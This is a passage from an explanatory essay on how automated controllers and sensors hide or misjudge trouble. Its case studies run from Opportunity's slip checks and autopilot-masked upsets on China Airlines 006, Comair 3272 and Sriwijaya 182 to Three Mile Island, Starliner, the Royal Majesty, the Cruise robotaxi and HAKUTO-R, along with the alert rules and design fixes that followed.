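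The drawback was that each camera step took nearly three minutes on the rover's 20 MHz processor, which limited the rover to about 10 metres an hour. It could cover about 120 metres an hour driving blind, using only the wheel count. The team therefore used the cameras on steep slopes and mostly drove blind on the plains. Steve Squyres, the principal investigator for the rovers' science instruments, said in *A Mars Rover's Great Escape* that the team drove blind only on terrain "that we think is very benign".

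On sol 446, in April 2005, Opportunity drove into a low pile of sand that the team later named Purgatory. Its wheels turned enough to drive 50 m, but the rover advanced only about 2 m and nearly buried them. At the usual speed for blind driving, 50 m takes about 25 minutes. Opportunity was stalled for most of that time, while its wheel count kept rising as if it were moving normally.

*Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) lists an existing check that stops the rover if a motor draws too much current. This catches a jammed wheel, but not one spinning in loose sand. Another check, much like Nav2's, requires the rover to cover a minimum distance in a given number of steps. Counting steps instead of seconds suits a machine that may stand still for three minutes to process images. At its normal speed of 3.7 cm/s,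 Opportunity would fail Nav2's default check even on firm ground. But the rover's step-based check was available only when the rover was choosing its own path, and without the cameras it would have relied on the same wheel count.

Getting out took 39 sols. The team commanded about 2 m of driving at a time, then used the cameras to measure how far the rover had moved. They reversed the usual logic of a stall detector, so the rover was to keep going if it had barely moved. If it had moved noticeably, or if the software couldn't match the images, it was to stop so that the team could look at the sand behind it. During the first eight sols, Opportunity never moved more than 7 cm in a day. On sol 484 the software failed to match the images three times because the rover had finally moved too far for the software to track the features.

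### Comparing the wheels with the cameras

The team then changed how Opportunity drove on sand, using a quantity called slip:

slip = 1 − (actual distance / commanded distance)

If the rover commands an arc of 25 cm and the cameras measure 17.1 cm, the slip is about 32%. At 100%, the wheels turn but the rover stays where it is. In the dune, 2 m of progress from 50 m of wheel travel was a slip of 96%. Slip can exceed 100% when the rover slides backward, which a wheel count would record as progress. Maimone and colleagues report 125% for Spirit on a slope of more than 25 degrees, which means that for every metre its wheels drove uphill, it slid 25 cm back down.

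Under the new routine, Opportunity drove blind for at most 5 m at first, then took camera images before and after a 20 cm step. If the rover's progress in that step fell below a set fraction of the commanded distance, it stopped for the day. The routine reduces how far the wheels can dig before a slip check, from the 50 m of sol 446 to about 5 m, but it doesn't prevent the rover from entering a dune.

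The idea came from Spirit's experience in late 2004, when the rover spent a week getting rid of a potato-sized rock that had jammed one of its wheels. Its drivers wanted a safeguard that took less time than running the cameras continuously, and checking only occasionally was a good compromise. Five metres of blind driving takes about two and a half minutes. If the check adds three more, the rover still averages more than 50 metres an hour, about five times its speed with continuous camera measurement. Faster computers reduce the time lost to checking. Maimone (2009), in *Planetary Rover Systems*, listed a processor of up to 200 MHz for Curiosity, the next rover, which had not yet launched, and expected its camera measurements to be faster too.

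Opportunity's slip check worked as intended on sol 603. The team had planned a 45 m drive with a slip limit of 40%. After the first 5 m segment, the check measured 44.5% slip, so the rover stopped, as Mars Daily's *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reported. Two sols later it drove back to rock.

According to Maimone, those 5 m of blind driving had produced about 4 m of progress. That is an average slip of 20%, well within the limit, so a check based on the whole segment would have let the rover continue. The actual check detected the problem because it measured slip over a short step at the end, when the rover was losing more of its grip.

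A second sensor helps only if it fails under different conditions from the first. Wheel counts fail on slippery ground, and cameras fail when there is nothing distinctive to look at. The sand on Opportunity's plains could be both slippery and featureless. The matching software often found too few features there, so the team pointed the cameras at the rover's own tracks. Overall, the software produced a measurement in 828 of 875 attempts on Opportunity, or about 95%.

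In the other 5% of cases, the software can't match the images, so the rover keeps its existing position estimate, which normally comes from the wheels. A check that didn't account for this would compare the wheel count with itself and find no slip. To prevent this, the drivers had to write commands that tested whether the camera measurement had succeeded, and decide what a failure meant. In the dune, a failure suggested that the rover had moved a long way, which was good news, but on a featureless plain it might only mean that the ground looked the same everywhere. The software also sometimes produced wrong measurements, so the team later limited how large a movement it would accept.

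The drivers could also combine the cameras with a landmark. When Opportunity was trying to drive away from a boulder called Wopmay, its commands required it to be close enough to a chosen point halfway through the drive before continuing. It slid sideways along a buried slab of rock and missed the point, so it didn't start the second half, which could have pushed its solar panels into the boulder. A minimum-distance check might well have passed this drive, because the rover was moving, though not where it should.

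Whether to stop or try again depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Maimone and colleagues put the delay from a stop by the slip check at one sol, compared with 39 for Purgatory. If *p* is the chance that driving on will bury the wheels like that again, stopping is worthwhile when 39 × *p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above about 2.6%. This assumes that stopping always prevents the trouble, and it leaves out the chance of losing the rover altogether, which would justify stopping at even lower odds. For a Nav2 robot on a smooth floor, another attempt takes perhaps 20 seconds and rarely makes matters worse, so six retries are reasonable. On sand, each extra turn of the wheels can dig the rover in deeper, and a retry may turn a one-day delay into weeks.

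## Accidents in which a controller hid its struggle

Opportunity's slip check worked because the rover's wheels were turning without moving it as expected. A struggling autopilot can pass that kind of check for minutes, because its corrections keep the aircraft level until they reach their limit.

An autopilot that hides its struggle is working as designed. It is a feedback controller, which measures the difference between the actual state and the desired one (the error) and acts to reduce it. Cruise control in a car does the same when it opens the throttle on a hill, and the better it holds the speed, the less a driver can learn about the hill from the speedometer.

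Suppose something pushes an aircraft off its heading, and the push grows by 1 unit a minute. The autopilot can push back with at most 10 units, and each unit it doesn't cancel turns the aircraft by 1 degree a minute. A simple autopilot pushes back in proportion to the heading error, say with 20 units for each degree, so it needs an error of only 0.35 degrees to cancel a push of 7 units.

| Minute | Push on the aircraft | Autopilot's correction | Push left over | Heading error |
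|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.25° |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.35° |
| 10 | 10 | 10 (limit) | 0 | 0.5° |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1° |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2.5° |
| 13 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 5° |

The heading drifts by half a degree in the first ten minutes, too little for anyone to notice. It drifts another 4.5 degrees in the next three minutes, and the drift keeps speeding up. The autopilot's correction, however, rises steadily from the start. An alert set at 70% of the correction limit would sound at minute 7, and a display could also show that the autopilot will run out of correction in about three minutes if the trend continues.

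Disconnecting the autopilot makes things worse. At minute 10, the autopilot's push of 10 units cancels an opposing push of 10 units. If the autopilot disconnects then, the aircraft faces an unopposed push of 10 units. With the autopilot still connected, the unopposed push would not have reached that size until minute 20. The pilot has to supply the whole correction within seconds, without having felt the push build up.

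David Woods, who co-wrote the NASA report on cockpit automation, calls this pattern decompensation. A system compensates for growing trouble until it exhausts its capacity, and then fails quickly.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was flying to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later, the engine flamed out. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder and shows the autopilot's correction growing while the aircraft's attitude barely changed.

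The uneven thrust tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but this autopilot could counter it only with the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It could move them only as far as a pilot would by turning the control wheel about 22 degrees.

| Time since thrust became uneven | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min 20 s | 7° left | about 2° left |
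| 2 min 00 s | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 2 min 33 s | 22.9° left (limit) | about 3° left |
| 2 min 48 s | at the limit | level |
| 3 min 23 s | 22° left | 23° right |
| 3 min 40 s | 20° left, captain disconnects autopilot | 64° right |

Between the first two rows, the correction nearly tripled and the bank changed by about one degree. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes.

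The captain was watching the falling airspeed, which was a real danger at that altitude. For most of this time his attitude indicator, the instrument that shows bank and pitch, showed level wings or a slight left bank. The control wheel showed the growing correction, but it wasn't part of his usual instrument scan, and with the autopilot flying, his hands weren't on it.

He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed. The 747 rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, where both pilots lost track of which way was up. They recovered at about 9,500 feet, after forces of up to 5 g had torn away parts of the tail. Two people were seriously hurt.

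The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, because the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. When the engine failed, the captain neither trimmed the rudder nor disconnected the autopilot, although his training called for both.

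An effort alert set at 70 percent of the autopilot's limit, or 16 degrees of wheel, would have come at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. The wheel had passed 16 degrees by the two-minute mark at the latest.

### Comair 3272

In January 1997, a Comair Embraer EMB-120, a twin-engined turboprop, was descending toward Detroit on autopilot through icing conditions. According to the NTSB's *Comair Findings*, a thin, rough layer of ice probably built up on its wings between 7,000 and 4,000 feet, and the pilots may not have been able to see it. Such ice adds drag and raises the aerodynamic stall speed.

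The autopilot flew a series of descents, turns and speed reductions, and the pilots may not have noticed that the aircraft was performing worse and worse. Speed and engine power would have changed with each new instruction from air traffic control anyway, so the crew had no steady baseline to compare them with.

According to the NTSB's full accident report, the aircraft was in a left turn at 15:54:10, flying at 156 knots with 23 degrees of bank. The control wheel began to move back to the right, but the left bank kept steepening. About ten seconds later the captain remarked on the low-speed indicator, then called for power. The autopilot disconnected at 15:54:24, with the speed down to 146 knots and the bank beyond 45 degrees.

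Until it disconnected, the autopilot had been holding the wheel about 18 degrees to the right. In less than two seconds, the wheel swung to 19 degrees left and the bank increased from 45 to 140 degrees, most of the way to upside down. The crash killed all 29 people on board. The stick shaker, which warns pilots of an approaching aerodynamic stall by shaking the controls, started only at about the moment the autopilot disconnected, because the warning system did not account for ice.

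The NTSB found that the autopilot had apparently worked normally throughout. It thought pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force needed to hold the turn, and would have sped up or responded in some other way. It also thought the crew might have avoided the upset if they had been warned when the bank first exceeded the maximum the autopilot could command.

But the NTSB attributed the probable cause to failures by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA had not set adequate standards for certifying aircraft for flight in icing conditions, required adequate minimum speeds for those conditions, or made sure that US airlines adopted an approved de-icing procedure.

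That procedure covered the inflatable rubber boots that break ice off the front edges of the wings. Comair told its pilots to wait until they saw a quarter to half an inch of ice, because many in the industry believed that inflating the boots too early would shape the ice into a shell the boots could no longer break. In April 1996 Embraer changed its own instructions to tell pilots to inflate the boots at the first sign of ice. By the time of the accident, only two of the seven US operators had adopted the change. The NTSB also faulted Comair's unclear guidance on minimum speeds and the crew's decision to fly so slowly in ice with the flaps retracted.

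The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a summary of the accident, lists six earlier icing incidents with this type of aircraft between 1989 and 1995. In all six, the aircraft lost speed and went into an uncommanded roll.

### Sriwijaya Air 182

On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 crashed into the Java Sea within five minutes of taking off from Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. Two of the aircraft's automatic controllers had masked the same fault.

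Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, found that friction or binding in the mechanism had made the right engine's thrust lever stick, according to AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash*. As the climb continued, the aircraft needed less thrust. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, could not move the right lever back, so it moved the left one back further than normal, according to AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021*.

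A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose each engine is producing 90 units of thrust, and the total needed falls from 180 to 120. Normally both engines would drop to 60. With the right one stuck at 90, the left has to drop to 30. The total is still 120, so the speed and rate of climb look right, even though the right engine is pushing three times as hard as the left.

The uneven thrust was then turning the aircraft left, so the autopilot commanded a roll to the right. This countered the turn for a time, but as the thrust difference grew, the 737 rolled left anyway.

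Aviacionline's *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya Air crash* reports that an automatic voice warning of "bank angle" sounded at 37 degrees of left bank. AINonline's *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022) reports that the autopilot disengaged at about 10,700 feet and the bank then exceeded 45 degrees. The flight recorder stopped less than half a minute later.

The crew could have seen the trouble in the engine gauges, the attitude indicator and the two thrust levers, which sit side by side and were moving apart. KNKT concluded that they had enough time to notice. The Jakarta Post's *Sriwijaya Air 2021 crash due to mechanical problems, final probe report says* (2022) reported that KNKT cited complacency and confirmation bias. The crew were expecting a right turn and the control wheel was turned to the right, so they may have assumed that the aircraft was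 rolling right, when the wheel showed only the autopilot's input. The captain's thinking is partly guesswork, though, because the cockpit recorder didn't capture the captain's voice, according to The Daily Star's *2021 Sriwijaya air crash*.

The aircraft had a monitor that was supposed to disconnect the autothrottle when the engines' thrust differed too much. The monitor relied partly on the position of the spoilers, which rise when the autopilot makes a large roll correction, so it was measuring how much the autopilot was correcting. KNKT found that the monitor acted late because the spoiler reading it received was too low.

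Maintenance was a separate failure. The aircraft's logs recorded 65 autothrottle problems since 2013, and mechanics had not fixed them before the accident, according to TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022). Airlines are allowed to fly without a working autothrottle because pilots can set the thrust by hand.

### What a report of effort could have changed

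These accidents began with a faulty engine, ice and a stuck lever. Better maintenance or de-icing procedures could have prevented at least two of them without any change to the autopilot. A report of the autopilot's effort could only have given the crews more time.

The flight recorder data from the China Airlines accident make it possible to separate masking from poor monitoring. For the first 2 minutes and 48 seconds, the autopilot masked the problem, and the attitude indicator gave the captain little reason to worry. The masking then ended, and for the next 52 seconds the same instrument showed a growing bank to the right. The captain missed it, even though the instrument was right next to the airspeed indicator he was watching.

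The NTSB cited research showing that people monitor automation poorly, and that a person who has been monitoring needs time to work out what is happening before taking control. Designers should therefore plan for the possibility that a crew will eventually miss a slowly turning wheel, rather than rely on crews to pay more attention.

The accidents also suggest that another gauge would not have helped much. All three autopilots showed their effort by moving the control wheel, but they were still "strong, silent systems" in practice because nothing called attention to the wheel or explained what its position meant. A captain who doesn't look at the attitude indicator probably won't look at an effort gauge either, but is more likely to notice an audible alert.

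### What US rules ask of autopilots near their limits

After the Comair crash, the NTSB recommended that pilots of turboprop airliners disconnect the autopilot whenever they turn on the anti-ice systems. It also wanted all airliners with autopilots, new and existing, to sound a warning when bank or pitch exceeds the autopilot's command limits.

That warning responds to the aircraft's attitude, so it comes late if the autopilot masks the problem well. On the China Airlines 747, a warning set at 25 or 30 degrees of bank would have sounded less than 17 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, while an alert based on the control wheel would have sounded at least 100 seconds before.

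The FAA's February 2001 policy statement, *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, acknowledges that crews cannot be relied on to notice an autopilot's trouble from the feel and sound of the aircraft alone. It calls for an audible and visual caution before the situation would take exceptional skill to handle, and preferably early enough for the pilots to get their hands on the controls. The autopilot's effort can be grounds for a caution, for example when it has been close to its maximum roll authority for a set time.

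The binding rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, is less specific. The version in force in June 2026 limits how much an aircraft may lurch when an automatic control function disconnects. In normal conditions the disturbance must be minor. In rare or abnormal conditions it may be larger, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The rule also requires a visible and audible warning after the autopilot disconnects, and protection against unsafe speeds, but it doesn't mention an alert for an autopilot that is nearing its limit.

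The alert appears in the advisory circular that accompanies the rule, FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), under the heading "bark before bite". A circular describes one acceptable way to comply, so a manufacturer can propose another. This one asks manufacturers to consider timely alerts in three situations:

- the autopilot holds a sustained roll command, which could mean uneven ice, fuel or thrust
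- it holds a sustained pitch command, for example because the automatic trim has failed
- the aircraft exceeds the bank or pitch angles that the autopilot is designed to stay within

The FAA prefers the autopilot to stay connected while it is holding a large correction, which makes sense because disconnecting would remove that correction all at once. If the autopilot does disconnect automatically, it should alert the pilots first, with enough time for them to recognise the problem and take over.

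FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which introduced the current rule, covers only new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so many older aircraft are exempt. The NTSB had asked for the warning it recommended to be added to existing aircraft as well. The Sriwijaya 737 was 26 years old when it crashed, so it was built about a decade before the rule.

Some light aircraft have a simpler alert. Garmin's *G5 Electronic Flight Instrument Pilot's Guide for Certified Aircraft* describes a "TRIM UP" or "TRIM DOWN" message that appears when the autopilot lacks the elevator authority to reach the desired flight condition. The pilot learns what is wrong and which way to correct it, but only once the autopilot can no longer fly as commanded. In the ten-unit example, the message would appear at minute 10, not minute 7.

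### Insulin pumps at their maximum or minimum

Automated insulin pumps have the same problem over a period of hours. The pump reads the wearer's glucose level from a sensor under the skin and adjusts the flow of insulin to keep glucose in a target range. If the tube into the body starts to leak, the pump can compensate by delivering more insulin, and the glucose readings may look acceptable for a while.

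Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, alerts the wearer when its automatic mode has delivered insulin at its maximum or minimum rate for a few hours. It then prompts the wearer for a glucose reading from a drop of blood.

That reading serves the same purpose as the cameras on Opportunity. A long spell at the maximum delivery rate may mean a leak, an illness or a meal that the wearer didn't enter. It may also mean that the sensor is reading too high, in which case the pump is driving glucose down toward a dangerous level while its data show high glucose. A long spell at the minimum can come from exercise, or from a sensor that reads too low while glucose is climbing. The delivery rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause, but a blood test can at least show whether the sensor is wrong.

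A few hours would be far too long for an autopilot but is more reasonable for an insulin pump. Insulin takes hours to finish acting, and an alert every time the pump briefly reached its maximum would go off after many ordinary meals.

### False alarms and extra work

Manufacturers and others raised several objections when the FAA proposed its policy. One commenter argued that existing autopilots had proved safe and that alerts would make pilots more dependent on automation and less likely to keep watch. The FAA replied that the alerts would add to the crew's vigilance without replacing it, as ground-proximity warnings do. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much pilots relax when they expect a warning.

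Others pointed out that some of the proposed alert conditions occur in normal flight, so useful alerts would be hard to provide without frequent nuisance alarms. Real emergencies are so rare that even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. The FAA agreed that the alerts needed careful design and left the thresholds to the manufacturers.

The usual way to prevent false alarms is to sound the alert only if the high effort persists. Gusts may push an autopilot past 70% of its limit for a few seconds many times on a rough flight, but an engine failure keeps it there. If the alert required 30 seconds above the threshold, it would still have sounded on the China Airlines flight by 2 minutes 30 seconds, just before the autopilot reached its limit and at least 70 seconds before the captain disconnected it.

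On the Comair flight, the same delay would have made the alert useless. The wheel started moving back to the right about 14 seconds before the autopilot disconnected, and the cockpit recording ended 30 seconds after that movement began. A designer could add a much shorter delay for effort very close to the limit, but this would cause more false alarms in turbulence. Even an instant alert would have given the crew only a few seconds. The ice had been degrading the aircraft for several minutes before the roll began, so a warning based on the loss of speed and lift, or on the ice itself, would have been more useful.

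Some autopilots deliberately make large corrections, holding the controls off-centre to line up with the runway or compensate for a failed engine. The FAA exempts these functions from the alerts. It also exempts sudden faults that require immediate disconnection, such as a failed autopilot motor, because there is nothing to warn about beforehand.

An alert interrupts a crew that may already be busy, as the China Airlines crew was. But that captain was busy with the wrong problem, and an "autopilot near roll limit" alert would have pointed him to the one that was about to turn the aircraft over. For turboprops, the NTSB proposed instead that pilots fly by hand whenever the anti-ice systems are on. This lets them feel every change in the controls, but it also gives them more to do for the whole time they are in ice, even on flights where nothing goes wrong.

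## Accidents in which a system misjudged what it had reached

The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 kept correcting for a real error until it reached the limit of its control authority. In other accidents, the measurement itself is wrong because a clock, altitude, position or status flag stops matching the world, and the system moves on to its next step as if the value were right. The robot that measures distance by counting wheel turns makes the same mistake on ice, on a smaller scale.

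### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The simplest example is an indicator light at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The plant had installed this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light could not show whether the valve had stuck open again.

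According to BTW Media, the leak lasted about two hours and 22 minutes, until operators closed another valve further along the pipe. During that time the drain pipe was unusually hot, a sump in the reactor building was filling, and the coolant pressure was falling. Each of these was a sign of an open valve, but the operators had to work that out from scattered readings, while the light seemed to show directly that the valve was closed. The commission also blamed poor training.

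IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the root causes and calls the close command an inadequate proxy. A sensor on the valve would have shown whether it had closed. Even without one, labeling the light "close signal sent" would have made it accurate.

### Starliner's clock

A mission clock is also a proxy, because it shows only what a spacecraft should have done by now. Boeing's Starliner, a capsule built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, flew its first uncrewed test in 2019 with a clock that was off by hours.

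Starliner copied the time from its rocket, which sets the correct time during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown. NASA reported that a coding error made Starliner copy the time before the terminal count began. After the capsule separated from the rocket, its software used this wrong time to decide which manoeuvres to perform, so it acted as if the flight were at a different stage and did not perform the right ones.

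The separation itself was good evidence of how far the flight had got. Engineers know roughly how long after liftoff it should happen, so software could have compared that time with the clock and found a difference of hours, but evidently no such comparison stopped the sequence.

Flight controllers on the ground could have corrected the capsule, but radio interference intermittently kept them from sending it commands. NASA treated the interference as a separate fault, but it made the clock error more serious because controllers can fix an error only if their commands reach the spacecraft. Aerospace America noted that the test was cut short.

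The clock error led Boeing and NASA to search the software for similar problems during the flight. They found one in the sequence that separates the crew capsule from its service module and corrected it in time. The review team later drew up 61 corrective and preventive actions for the two software errors, including end-to-end tests on simulators that resemble the real flight system closely enough to expose such faults. Clock errors in particular need end-to-end tests because a test that starts after liftoff, with the clock already set, would never run the faulty step.

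### The Royal Majesty's position

Comparing two estimates doesn't help if both have the same source. The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to its GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes later, and the receiver soon lost the satellite signal permanently. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading, speed and last known position.

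Dead reckoning did not correct for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. When the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 33 hours after losing the signal, it was 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The drift averaged only half a knot, while the ship was making about 14 knots on the last afternoon before the grounding.

To detect bad position data, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS receiver's position by more than 200 metres. At half a knot, a ship drifts that far in about 13 minutes. But once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log and made the same error, so the alarm stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

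The receiver signaled the change only weakly. It chirped for one second and showed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) on a small display in the chart room, behind the main console. It could trigger a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. It also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark, because they expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blank fields or stop transmitting. The main console therefore kept showing the ship on its planned track.

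The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plots repeated the error.

The officers could have caught the error by checking landmarks, but they used the position estimate to interpret them. On the second evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, and he didn't think he needed to because the GPS position matched. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have missed the buoy.

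Lookouts then reported red lights that aren't normally visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. A depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. The ship struck the shoal at 10:25 p.m. with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

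The officers had some reason to take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the GPS was working. Earlier GPS failures had made the ship's position jump on the display, which usually set off the autopilot's alarm. The NTSB concluded that the officers had come to rely on this backup alarm instead of checking the receiver's status display. This time the position moved smoothly, as it would on a normal voyage.

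### The Cruise robotaxi's pullover

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. Almost immediately it started again and dragged her about 20 feet.

The engineering firm Exponent traced this second movement to two errors, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The car's software recorded a frontal impact as a side impact because it located the impact from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the car's lidar detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. The software's response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane, while a frontal impact would have led to an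 emergency stop.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move any further to pull over. But its map had a mislabelled lane edge, and the software did not accept the spot as a valid stopping place, so the car drove on to pull over elsewhere.

| Time after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian and triggers the anti-lock brakes |
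| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Traction control activates as the pedestrian's body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel rotation puts the car in a degraded state, which makes it stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The dragging ended when a wheel check, similar to the Mars rover's slip check, detected that one wheel's rotation didn't match the others. The system stopped the car because it suspected a malfunction, but didn't identify the cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

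The collision software misjudged where the pedestrian was. It already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so recognizing her better would not necessarily have prevented the movement. Koopman therefore argues that the car should have stayed still after the collision until remote staff had assessed the scene. They connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Waiting would have blocked a lane, and Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars that held up traffic. But a brief obstruction is justified when the car has just hit something that could be a person.

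The car's first reports left out the dragging. Within seconds it sent remote staff a three-second video of the collision, and about three minutes later it sent a 14-second one. Both ended before the car pulled over. At least one remote worker had seen the car pulling over on the live feed. But Cruise first classified the crash as minor, based on the remote team's description, and took about two hours to raise it to the most serious level. At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise director who had examined the remote team's data told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

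Cruise then failed to tell regulators and city officials clearly about the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met them later that day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report for Cruise includes Exponent's analysis, the company's representatives played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging. In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put the company in the best possible light. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

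In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the company's description of the defect, quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a car might try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

### HAKUTO-R and the rejected rangefinder

A check meant to reject implausible data can also reject a correct measurement, as happened on the HAKUTO-R lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace.

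The lander began its descent from about 100 km above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. ispace (2023) reported that the lander was upright, ready to touch down, and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, but its software estimated the altitude as zero when it was still about 5 km up. At 1 metre per second, it would have needed another 83 minutes of powered descent to reach the ground. It kept sinking slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell to the surface.

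As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground below it dropped by about 3 km. Its laser rangefinder correctly measured the sudden increase in height, according to Mehta in *Moon Monday #129*. But the reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than the allowed limit, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude data from then on.

A simplified example shows why such an error can last. Suppose the software rejects any reading more than 1 km from its estimate. After a rejection, it updates the estimate using only the lander's calculated motion.

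| Moment | Estimated altitude | Rangefinder reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rim | 10 km | 10 km | Accepted |
| Just past the rim | 10 km | 13 km | Rejected |
| After another 5 km of descent | 5 km | 8 km | Rejected |
| End of the planned descent | 0 km | 3 km | Rejected |

The estimate tracks the descent perfectly but never recovers from the 3 km step, because the software uses the wrong estimate to reject every reading that could correct it. The real error was about 5 km, so the drop at the rim probably accounts for only part of it.

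ispace had included the filter for a sensible reason. A faulty rangefinder can produce wild readings, and a lander that followed them might fire its engine at the wrong moment. But the company changed the landing site after completing a major design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. A difference that looked like a broken sensor in the design was an ordinary feature of the landscape.

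The descent appeared to be going as expected until the scheduled landing time, about 1:43 a.m. An estimated altitude near zero and a speed below 1 metre per second at that moment would have looked like a successful landing, but there was no contact with the ground. A lander can't keep sinking for minutes after reaching the surface, so continued descent at an estimated altitude of zero was a reason to doubt the estimate and try the rangefinder again.

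### How to settle a disagreement

When a sensor and an estimate disagree, software can look at how the difference changes, because its size alone doesn't show which one is wrong. In the simplified example, the rangefinder reading falls by 5 km when the estimate does, so the sensor is responding to the descent. A reading that jumps around or freezes is more likely to come from a broken sensor. However, a faulty sensor that always reads 3 km too high would also pass this test.

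A terrain map would have helped more on the Moon. If the software expects a 3 km drop at the rim, a sudden increase in the altitude reading confirms the lander's position, and an unchanged reading is suspect. But a map can also be wrong, and the Cruise car's map contributed to its error. The expected readings also have to change whenever the route does.

Another option is to add a third source and go with the majority, but this works only if the sources fail independently. On the Royal Majesty, a vote between the GPS receiver, the autopilot's calculation and the ship's Loran-C receiver would have favoured the wrong position by two to one. Loran-C, which finds a ship's position from radio stations on land, showed the right location when the crew checked it after the grounding. A designer would have had to count the GPS receiver and the autopilot as one source once both were using the same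 compass and speed log.

The NTSB concluded that an automatic comparison of GPS with Loran-C, with an alarm for large differences, might have prevented the grounding. The 200-metre limit would have been much too strict, because the crew expected the two systems to differ by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda. A two-mile limit would have allowed for that. At the ship's average drift, the difference would have passed two miles within about six hours, even if a mile of normal disagreement had initially offset the drift. The crew would still have had more than a day to respond.

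Relying on officers to make this comparison didn't work. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems' positions at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, they would have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

If the software can't resolve a disagreement between sources, the best response depends on whether the machine can safely wait. A robotaxi that has stopped after a collision can usually stay where it is. The Royal Majesty could have slowed down while its officers checked the chart. A lunar lander has limited fuel and nowhere safe to pause, so its designers have to decide before launch which source to trust at each stage. The lander may hit the ground at speed if it uses an altitude reading that is too high, or hover until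 its tanks are empty if it uses an estimate that is too low.

### Showing where an estimate comes from

A display can also show what its estimate is based on. This doesn't require software to decide which source is right and is often inexpensive. The Royal Majesty's main console could have shown "estimated position, no satellite signal for 31 hours" next to the ship's symbol.

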